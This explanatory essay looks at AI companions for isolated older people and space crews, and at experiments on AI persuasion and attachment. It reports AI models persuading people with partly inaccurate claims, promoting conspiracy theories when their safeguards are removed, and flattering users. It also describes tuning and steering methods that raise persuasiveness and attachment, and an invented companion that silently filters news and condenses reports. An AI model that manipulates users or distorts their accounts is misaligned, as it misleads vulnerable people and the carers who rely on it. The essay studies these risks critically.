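# Can an AI companion shape an isolated person's beliefs and how the world sees that person?

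## What does it mean for a companion to be someone's only contact?

A companion AI is a conversational system that keeps a person company over time. It can be a phone app, a speaker, a doll or a small tabletop robot. An ordinary voice assistant waits for a command, but a companion often speaks first, and it draws on what the person said last week or last year. South Korean cities and the state of New York give such devices to older people who live alone, and Germany's space agency has sent one into orbit. For someone who sees few other people, a companion can come to relay much of the information that passes between them and the outside world.

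An AI companion's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a conversation. Developers then train the model further for particular jobs (post-training), and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits techniques of this kind with a growing share of recent progress. The operator, which is the company, agency or state body that runs the companion, writes instructions on what character to play, which subjects to raise and what to avoid. Users normally never see these instructions. The software also stores notes on the user (memory) and feeds them back to the model when they seem relevant, so two people who ask the same product the same question may get different answers.

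It is easy to underrate how much a companion's operator shapes what it says. According to Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), the South Korean doll Hyodol converses through ChatGPT but also uses scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, drew from her interviews with older people. She wanted the doll to be like a grandchild who loves its users unconditionally, so it says "I love you". Intuition Robotics, the Israeli maker of a tabletop robot named ElliQ, chose a joke instead. Its co-founder Dor Skuler explained in WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors, but ElliQ isn’t one-size-fits-all* that if a user declares love to ElliQ, the robot might answer, "Thank you, that makes my processor overheat." Both lines were design decisions, and the underlying language model probably had little to do with either.

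A slant is a consistent tilt in what a companion says, leaves out or stresses, whether or not anyone intended it. One well-known slant is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

### Who uses companions, and how alone they are

Isolation is having few contacts, while loneliness is the feeling of having too few. Either can occur without the other, and a companion can reduce loneliness while increasing isolation. Martha Lipham, one of the ElliQ users whom WAMC interviewed, lives in a residence for older people in Elmira, New York. She liked the bingo night there but preferred ElliQ to the other players, so one Thursday she stayed in her apartment to talk to the robot. She was presumably less lonely that evening, but she also saw fewer people. The state claims a 95% fall in loneliness among ElliQ users. Even if that figure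 is accurate, it doesn't measure how many of them gave up time with people to talk to the robot.

Isolation matters for a companion's influence because an isolated person has fewer people around who could contradict the companion. This is different from loneliness, which may make a person want to listen to the companion more.

Most people who use AI for company are not isolated in this sense. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a May 2026 survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counts 27% of online American adults as companion users, but its definition is very loose. It includes anyone who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, so a person who once asked for a funny poem counts. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% of these users chose friends and family, 11% chose the AI, and 27% valued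 both about equally.

Among people aged 65 and over, the share of companion users falls to 14%. Governments buy dolls and robots for this age group, but the numbers are far smaller. The maker of Hyodol dolls counted about 14,500 in South Korea in June 2026, and New York State counted 900 ElliQ robots in homes there. A survey of internet users also misses people without internet access, some of whom are likely to be among the most isolated. So the group for whom a companion might be nearly the only contact is, for now, probably small and poorly measured.

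### Degrees of mediation

A companion's inward influence is its effect on what the person believes, feels and decides. An outward report is anything it tells others about the person, whether in an alert, a summary, a relayed message or a public account. How much effect either can have depends on what other information the person and the outsiders have.

| Degree | What reaches the person | What others learn about the person |
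|---|---|---|
| One contact among many | Family, friends, news media and the companion, each separately | Mostly what the person tells them directly |
| Main company | Most of the day's talk comes from the companion, though people still call or visit | What the person tells them, plus some data from the companion |
| Main channel | The companion also brings news and family messages; a telephone, a television or a visitor remains | Mostly the companion's messages and summaries, with an occasional check |
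| Sole mediator | All news and messages pass through the companion | All news and messages pass through the companion |

A companion is a main channel rather than a sole mediator if the person also has a second source. A second source is any channel to the world that the companion and its operator do not control. A weekly telephone call from a daughter is enough. The mother can ask whether something she heard is true, and the daughter can hear for herself how her mother sounds. If that call is the mother's only second source, losing it means losing both of these checks.

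The scale doesn't show that inward and outward mediation can differ. A man may have a radio, a newspaper and talkative neighbours while the agency responsible for his care knows him only through a dashboard. The scale also doesn't show whether the companion carries messages or composes them. A video call through a robot's screen still shows a daughter's face and carries her own words. When software reports that a user "slept badly and seems low", somebody has to trust the software's choice of words.

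### Dolls and robots in the home

Hyodol is a soft doll in the shape of a small child. When its owner comes home, it asks, "Grandma, where have you been?" During the day it sings, gives reminders about meals and medicine, and asks for a pat on the head. Similar dolls give household advice. Ahn So-hyun, who is 72 and nearly blind, told The Korea Herald (*Can AI robots replace family?*) that hers, Chorong, tells her to drink warm water, check the gas and watch out for telephone scams. In these accounts, the dolls mostly express affection and care, and say little about public affairs.

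The doll sends other people more information than its looks suggest. With the user's prior consent, welfare workers receive recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain. Deccan Herald (2024) reported that the doll asks health questions twice a day and that carers use an app to exchange voice messages with the user, make group announcements and follow motion data. The system notifies family members if its sensors detect an emergency, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* describes how the product began as comfort for lonely people, with some reminders, and later turned towards tracking their daily patterns through seven sensors in its head, neck, hands and feet.

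Some users of the Hyodol doll have very few other contacts. Bang Chun-ja, 78, has limited contact with her only daughter, who lives far away and has health problems of her own. Another user, Kim Young-bun, told Ma and Van Trieste, in *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*, that nobody visits her home. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties who rarely meets friends, was without his doll for a month while it was being repaired, and he just waited for it to come back. Hyodol is the main company these people have, although a welfare worker or nurse is still involved and can in principle visit. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the doll to Bang, told Arab News that she had seen it ease depression, but she worried that families might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents. A user could then move up the scale without any change to the doll.

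The robot ElliQ looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has had one for about four years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the routine in *Forget Gen Z*. In the morning, ElliQ asks him how he slept, gives him the weather and perhaps suggests a workout. Later it may show him pictures of the Grand Canyon or connect him to a bingo game with hundreds of other users. It remembers details about him. WAMC reported in 2023 that the average user in New York's programme interacts with the robot 37 times a day. More than half of those exchanges are purely for company.

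Two other functions that bring information to the user make ElliQ closer to a main channel than Hyodol is. Intuition Robotics advertises "personalized news and stories", so something in the system picks which news each user hears. CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* mentions that New York's Office for the Aging can send health and emergency messages through the devices, so a public agency can reach residents at home in a voice they already know.

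ElliQ, a companion robot from Intuition Robotics, carries texts, photos and video calls between the user and approved relatives. One primary contact also receives wellness updates, such as how the user slept or is feeling, according to the company's *What can I do as an ElliQ contact?* Under its *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), a caregiver whose service the user has linked may see the record of medicines taken. The policy also says the company may share personal information in an emergency, with or without notice to the user. Fortune (2023) reported that when one woman fell at home, the robot called her neighbour and then her daughter in another state.

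A companion's influence on a person and its influence on how others see that person reinforce each other. In a brochure promoting daily monitoring of pain, sleep and mood through conversation, Intuition Robotics says that users' trust in ElliQ "enables honest reporting". This is a marketing claim, but it is plausible that trust has this effect. The drawback is that as the bond grows closer, the person discloses more, and other people can come to rely more on the companion's account of them.

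New York's users still have other contacts. The Office for the Aging, which screens out people with dementia, continues its home visits and wellness programmes and describes the robots as filling the hours in between. Niemiec mows his own lawn and trims his trees. Rosemary Uzzo, another user, keeps up with friends and colleagues and mainly wants ElliQ to read her poetry, so for her it is one contact among many. For someone with no telephone and no visitors, ElliQ could be a main contact. Where a system falls on the scale therefore depends as much on the household as on the product.

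### Crews far from Earth

Space crews are isolated by their work, and engineers have built companions for them too. CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion) is a floating robot about the size of a medicine ball that Airbus and IBM developed for Germany's space agency. It reached the International Space Station in 2018, where the astronaut Alexander Gerst evaluated it. Airbus' *CIMON, the International Space Station's first "free flyer," integrates artificial intelligence* lists its tasks as displaying procedures, answering questions, giving warnings and providing a link to ground control. The makers also planned for it to find ways to counter stress and "group think". Astronauts can press a button to keep it out of their conversations.

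CIMON was never close to being an astronaut's only contact. Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson point out in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* that it relied on computers on Earth and could not work without a connection, which an astronaut could also use to talk to people. One astronaut instructor they interviewed saw no reason why a crew member on a spacewalk would turn to an AI instead of a colleague on the ground with whom he or she had trained. CIMON's successor, CIMON 2, could also detect emotional tone, but the crew still had one another and live voice contact with Earth.

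Astronauts travelling to Mars will lose live conversation with Earth. A message and its answer will take up to 42 minutes, according to Bensch and colleagues. At that delay, twenty remarks and their replies would take fourteen hours. Crew and family can still exchange recorded messages, but the mission may take three years. A companion on board would answer at once. Gushin and Ryumin therefore proposed a social robot or virtual assistant that would present news and entertainment, listen actively, and track the astronauts' emotional state from their speech and faces, according to *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (Sharp, Kelson and colleagues, 2025). The same system would be both the crew's main source of information from outside and a tool for observing them.

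Almost no evidence shows how people would fare with an AI companion as their only contact. Sharp and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2024 for studies of virtual reality or AI as a support for mood in space and similar settings. From 3,390 records they kept 19 studies, all on virtual reality.

COSMIC (Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues, 2026) is an AI companion for analog astronauts, people who rehearse a mission inside a closed habitat on Earth. It combines a language model with an animated face and two kinds of memory, one for the current session and one for the whole mission, so it can refer back to earlier events and confidences. It offers supportive talk, guided meditation and walkthroughs for simulated spacewalks. The researchers plan for up to 30 analog astronauts at the LunAres Research Station to spend at least 20 minutes a day with COSMIC over 14 days. The study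 keeps transcripts of the conversations under pseudonyms as research data and deletes the audio after transcription. It also collects questionnaires and measurements of heart rate and sleep.

In pilot missions, the average score on a standard loneliness questionnaire fell from 40.4 to 36.6, and perceived stress fell from 18.4 to 17.0. It is too early to conclude much from these numbers because the pilot had no comparison group, and the main study will compare its crews with historical data instead of assigning people at random. The paper does not give the number of pilot participants, but the average ratings on individual items are all multiples of 0.2, which, together with their reported spreads, is consistent with a group of five. Those users found COSMIC clear and friendly but scored it slightly below neutral for stimulation. COSMIC was not their only contact, since they had their crewmates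 around them for all but 20 minutes of the day.

Mars is the nearest case to full mediation, but it falls short mainly because crew members would have each other. An astronaut there has company but no live contact with Earth, while a widow in an apartment can phone people instantly but may have nobody to call. Full mediation would require someone to lack both company and live contact, and a companion to carry every message to and from them. This is still hypothetical, and none of these four systems comes close to it.

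### An invented case

Combining care, company and contact with the outside world in one device is an old idea. *Study of the Importance of Adequacy to Robot Verbal and Non Verbal* (2012) describes Robadom, a project for a home robot that would watch over older people, remind them to take their medicine, talk and play with them, start video calls with their family and tell them the news. Its intended users had cognitive impairments, so they would have been less able than most people to notice if something was wrong.

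Dora, an invented example, is 80 and lives alone. A companion on her kitchen table reads her the news each morning, relays messages to and from her daughter, who lives abroad, and sends a care worker a report every Friday. A private company runs it under a contract with her town. In the milder version of this example, the companion is Dora's main channel, but she can also use a telephone and a neighbour drops in. In the stricter version, the companion is her sole mediator, because she can no longer hear well enough to use the telephone or see well enough to read or watch television, the neighbour has moved away, and the care worker comes only if the Friday report gives a reason to visit.

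On an ordinary day, the companion picks five news items for Dora out of several hundred. When her daughter writes four anxious paragraphs about why she cannot come in the spring, it gives Dora the gist in two sentences. Dora says that she was awake half the night but rather enjoyed the quiet, and on Friday the care worker reads only "poor sleep". Dora cannot see what her daughter wrote, and the care worker doesn't know that Dora enjoyed the quiet, even though nobody has lied or meant any harm.

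## How far can talking with an AI change beliefs?

So far, Dora's companion has not tried to change her mind. The best evidence on whether it could comes from experiments in which people type with a chatbot for about ten minutes while it argues for a position the researchers chose. The chatbots usually succeed, and they now beat skilled human persuaders. Their effect on an 80-year-old who talks to a familiar device over breakfast is harder to predict, because some differences between her situation and the experiments make persuasion more likely and others make it less likely.

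### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to one of two groups. In the treatment group an AI argues for the statement, and in the control group it chats about something neutral. Everybody then rates the statement again.

Since only chance decides who has which conversation, a clear gap between two large groups at the end must come from the arguments. The control group matters because ratings drift when people answer the same question twice, and because a pleasant chat might change someone's answers whatever its topic. Researchers also allow for where each person started. In simplified form, they fit this equation:

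*final rating = a + b × (first rating) + e × (treated)*

Here "treated" is 1 for people who heard the arguments and 0 for everyone else. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how final ratings depend on first ratings without the arguments, and *e* is the effect of the arguments in percentage points.

Suppose Dora's town wants to stop its evening bus, and residents' agreement with the plan averages 40. After the conversations, the treated group averages 52 and the control group 42. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because agreement also rose by 2 points in the control group. This average effect doesn't mean that 10% of the residents changed sides, and it doesn't show what would happen to Dora. Every treated resident might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 while the rest didn't move. A resident who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the plan, while one who goes from 46 to 56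 now leans towards it.

Some experiments measure the share of people who do something, such as sign a petition, instead of averaging ratings. A 10-point effect on that share means ten more signatures for every hundred people. A 20-point effect on the share who sign isn't necessarily a bigger change than a 10-point effect on an average rating.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

In the hardest test so far, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Across three experiments on opinions, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, each about one of ten British policy positions. The text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their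 partner was a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Average effect on the rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Typically about 10,000 earlier conversations at work; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Semi-finalists or better in a major international competition; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
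| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | Two further four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | Same instructions as the unrestricted AI, with limits on its replies | about 9.7 |
| AI without restrictions | Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | about 12.9 |

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, and the best four people in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

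The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily have been due to chance.

Slowing down the AI made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater needed 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI probably argues no better than a champion debater line by line, but it gets far more material into the same conversation.

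A fourth experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but participants were deciding about only £1, which they had just received.

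### Changing minds and getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) examined whether changed opinions lead to action. They asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

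How much a version of the AI changed opinions showed little relation to how many signatures it gathered. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both comparisons have few data points, so a moderate link could still exist. They also compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

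Giving information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies gained the most signatures, adding 23.7 points. The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

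For a companion, this matters at least as much as the opinion results. An operator who wanted Dora to sign something or give money might not need to change any of her beliefs. The operator could find something she already half agreed with and have the companion ask her to support it.

### Where the persuasive power comes from

Before the study in which AI beat the debaters, Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues tested which components of AI persuasion mattered. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

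Bigger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. Post-training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would shift opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a large commercial model. A company that makes AI companions wouldn't need a frontier laboratory's budget to copy the method.

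Much of the persuasion seems to come from claims that someone could check. When the researchers instructed models to supply facts and evidence, the average effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values were less persuasive. In the later contest with debaters, the number of claims per conversation was also closely correlated with persuasion for both humans and AI.

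Some evidence goes against that account. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven commercial models on 19,145 people in the United States, reusing the same instruction to argue from information. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but it nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. When GPT-5 chose its own approach, it often urged people to act, for example by contacting a representative. Across the models, such calls to action were associated with larger shifts in opinion, while named sources and numbers were not. However, the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and a model may urge action more often when the user already seems receptive.

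Volume clearly matters, since restricting it erased the AI's lead. But the restriction reduced words and speed as well as claims, so we can't conclude that the claims alone produced that lead.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with real campaign advertising. Talking with an AI raised the share of people who supported lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted at most a minute and the chatbot typically wrote over 600 words, so people also spent more time with the AI. In the second experiment, Claude had the largest average effect (18.7 points) and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest (11.8). The margins of error overlap, but Claude came first and Grok last on nearly every comparison. The choice of underlying model could therefore change how persuasive a companion is, even if its name and voice stay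 the same.

### Personal arguments and accurate ones

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalizing an AI's messages made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than one point. But a companion that has talked with someone every morning for four years may store far more about them than a few survey answers contain. No experiment here tested that kind of knowledge, which might help a companion choose when to make an argument as well as which one to make.

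The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that they rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with every setting tuned for persuasion would move ratings by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains in persuasion, because a model explicitly told to make things up persuaded no better. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that has to make many claims runs out of good ones.

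Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's feeling that the partner had lied. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### Correcting false beliefs and planting them

AI persuasion can also leave people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence point by point. Among 2,190 believers, belief fell by about 20% on average. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

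An AI can also strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The ordinary version had about the same effects. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI grew more. This suggests that a user could come to like a companion more even as it misled them.

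When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote a conspiracy fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against one barely changed. Sometimes it refused to argue for the conspiracy. When it complied, it could still mislead by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which checking each of a companion's sentences for truth would not catch.

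### How long the change lasts

The claim of lasting change also began with the 2024 conspiracy experiment. According to the paper, as quoted by Nieman Lab, the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". Costello, Pennycook and Rand label their later data archive, *Data from*, a correction, but it still gives both the 20% reduction and the two months.

Changes in policy opinions have faded much faster. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The longest follow-up was in the contest with human persuaders, whose organisers wrote to participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their opinions, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also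 could not detect any remaining effect on donations when they offered participants another pound about four and a half months later.

The different follow-up times can't explain the whole contrast, since policy opinions had lost more than half their shift after one month and conspiracy beliefs had lost none after two. One guess is that a good rebuttal of a specific belief stays convincing because the believer seldom hears a better defence of the belief, while everyone keeps hearing both sides of an argument about taxes. No one has followed the conspiracy believers for ten months.

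Later work on conspiracies has had more mixed results. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method within days of two events, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points each time, even though the AI had few facts to work with. They also checked whether people became more sceptical about the next event. Two months after the first conversations, treated participants had roughly half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second Trump incident. But after the Kirk experiment, the preregistered test found no effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, though it did find slightly lower belief in conspiracies generally.

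Two smaller studies found that the effects did not fade, but they checked only two weeks later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that a conversation with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the gain was intact at 14 days. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot could make 53 people judge misconduct more strictly or more leniently, and that the shift remained after two weeks.

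In the moral study, the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first judgement was harsh and for strictness when it was mild. Extreme ratings tend to drift the same way when people repeat them, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the change, though the researchers report checks against this. Their conclusion that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker. It rests on participants finding the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing, but someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the speaker.

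### From a paid experiment to a kitchen table

Almost all these participants took part for money, and the AI had their attention throughout the task. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political argument in their free time. A companion can get attention more easily, since users like ElliQ's already talk with it many times a day. But most of that talk is small talk, and users might soon turn off a companion that lectured them about policy.

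Speech should weaken the effect too. The AI that beat the debaters showed 294 words on a screen at once. A device like Dora's would need about two minutes to say them at an ordinary speaking pace, and she could interrupt. That would still be faster than a debater can type, so some of the AI's advantage might remain. But these experiments used written text, and a warm voice may have effects of its own.

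Researchers also nearly always told the AI to persuade, so their results show roughly what a companion could do if its operator wanted it to change beliefs. They are a poor estimate of how an ordinary companion affects beliefs during everyday tasks, such as reminding someone to take a pill. An unintended slant would probably have a smaller effect per conversation, but it could appear in many more conversations.

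*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that suggests AI can influence people outside a survey. Researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot that stopped working as soon as their medical visit ended. Three to six months after the experiment, those patients still differed from others in the diagnostic tests they had. The single exposure may have changed what they asked their doctors for, or they may have started consulting other AI tools.

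The effect also depends on the person. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an exploratory study of 336 people, moderates seemed easier to convince, and some people with extreme views became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. In Costello and colleagues' work on AI that promotes conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. A long-standing companion user may well trust AI and use it often. Age made no reliable difference, which is mildly reassuring about older users, but people who take online surveys are unlikely to resemble an 80-year-old who can barely see a screen.

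The biggest difference may be that participants went back to their newspapers, families and search engines after the conversation. When Costello and colleagues followed a misleading conversation with one that corrected its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up below where it had started. A correction can therefore undo the effect, but if Dora's companion is her sole mediator, a correction can reach her only through the system that misled her.

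An isolated person may not learn to spot errors herself by talking with an accurate AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a four-week study in which an AI reliably corrected people's mistakes about true and false information while they were using it. When they then judged new items without help, their accuracy dropped by about 7.7 points from one session to the next. Fatigue may explain part of the drop, but a person who relies on an accurate companion could still be worse prepared if it becomes inaccurate.

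A companion could also repeat itself, and its user may be attached to it, but these one-off conversations didn't test the effect of either. It is also hard to know whether a companion's effects would fade as theirs did, because that depends on why opinions drift back. If people forget the argument, a single conversation about the evening bus would leave Dora with almost her original opinion by next year. But if the drift comes from hearing the other side, she might keep the opinion the companion gave her, since nobody else would bring up the bus.

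## Do attachment and loneliness add to its influence?

The people in those experiments had no existing relationship with the chatbots that persuaded them. Dora's companion wishes her good morning every day and asks after her knee, and she might miss it if it broke. Whether this adds to its influence depends partly on whether repeated contact creates attachment and whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. Loneliness matters too, because governments buy these devices for lonely people, who may react differently from the average volunteer. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that contact with a friendly AI creates some attachment, but much less evidence that attachment makes people easier to persuade. Most of the evidence about loneliness comes from surveys that cannot separate cause from effect.

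### Varying how friendly an AI is

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an AI encouraged friendship with its users and randomly assigned people to the different versions. Random assignment matters because people who are fond of a companion probably differed from people who aren't before they ever used one, so simply comparing the two groups would prove little.

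They used Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available language model from Meta. As a model of this kind processes a conversation, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. From these they trained a steering vector, a further list of numbers that makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely when added to the model's own numbers partway through its processing:

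*new internal state = old internal state + λ × v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. With a *λ* of 1, the model joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. With a *λ* of −1 it was cold and formal, and with 0 it behaved as usual. The trial also used doses of −0.5 and 0.5.

Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can get a model to drop them. In simulated conversations where the user asked the AI to change its manner halfway through, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

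About 2,000 British adults then talked with their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, and half debated government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session, so the researchers could see which effects needed repeated contact. The table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial.

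| What participants reported | Difference between friendly and cold versions, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The AI was more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| They felt connected to it and understood by it | 10.3 |
| They found it engaging | 7.4 |
| They felt sad when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| They were likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| They relied on it between conversations or used its advice and information | 2.7 |
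| They felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with it | 2.5 |
| They found it helpful | 0.2 (no detectable difference) |

The effects of friendliness generally peaked at a moderate dose, a *λ* of 0.5. The most effusive version was less likeable and produced less attachment than the moderately friendly one. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 other AI models on the same scale. The typical 2025 release scored about 0.28, and newer models tended to be friendlier than older ones. Ordinary chatbots may therefore be approaching the level that creates the most attachment, even if nobody is aiming for it.

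Over the month, participants grew a little tired of the friendly versions. They rated them 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose over the same weeks, slightly faster for the friendly versions. But most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of it may be a reaction to the ending.

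The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the study, participants could stay to say goodbye to the AI or leave immediately with the same pay, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Averaged across doses, participants were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions than to the cold ones.

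The 5.8-point rise in people's wish for future AI companionship is modest and appeared only with repeated contact. The researchers detected no such effect a month after a single session. Some participants reacted more strongly than the average. They came to like the AI less while feeling sadder each week to part from it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one. When the friendly version talked about emotional subjects and the cold one about policy, the difference was one more person in every 11.

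### Attachment outside the steering experiment

An existing attachment may carry over to a new product. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions, then had 110 of them chat with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. If Dora's town switched suppliers, she might transfer some of her attachment to the new companion. However, these participants had all chosen AI company before the study, and they could see two chatbots similarly without being equally fond of both.

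Dora did not choose her companion, so her situation is closer to that of the participants in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). The study randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game players who responded had kept playing at least for a while, but only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. Even allowing for Wordle's appeal, that is a low rate for a product that is supposed to become a friend. Three weeks with a companion evidently leaves most people able to stop using it, at least when they have other things to do and other people to talk to.

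### Whether a bond makes people easier to persuade

A direct test would vary the strength of the bond at random, have the AI argue for something, and measure how much people's views changed. Kirk and colleagues collected almost exactly these data. In the policy conversations, the AI argued in favour of a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. Each week participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The paper does not report whether the friendlier versions changed more minds or raised more money, and it leaves the moral and charity results for a separate manuscript.

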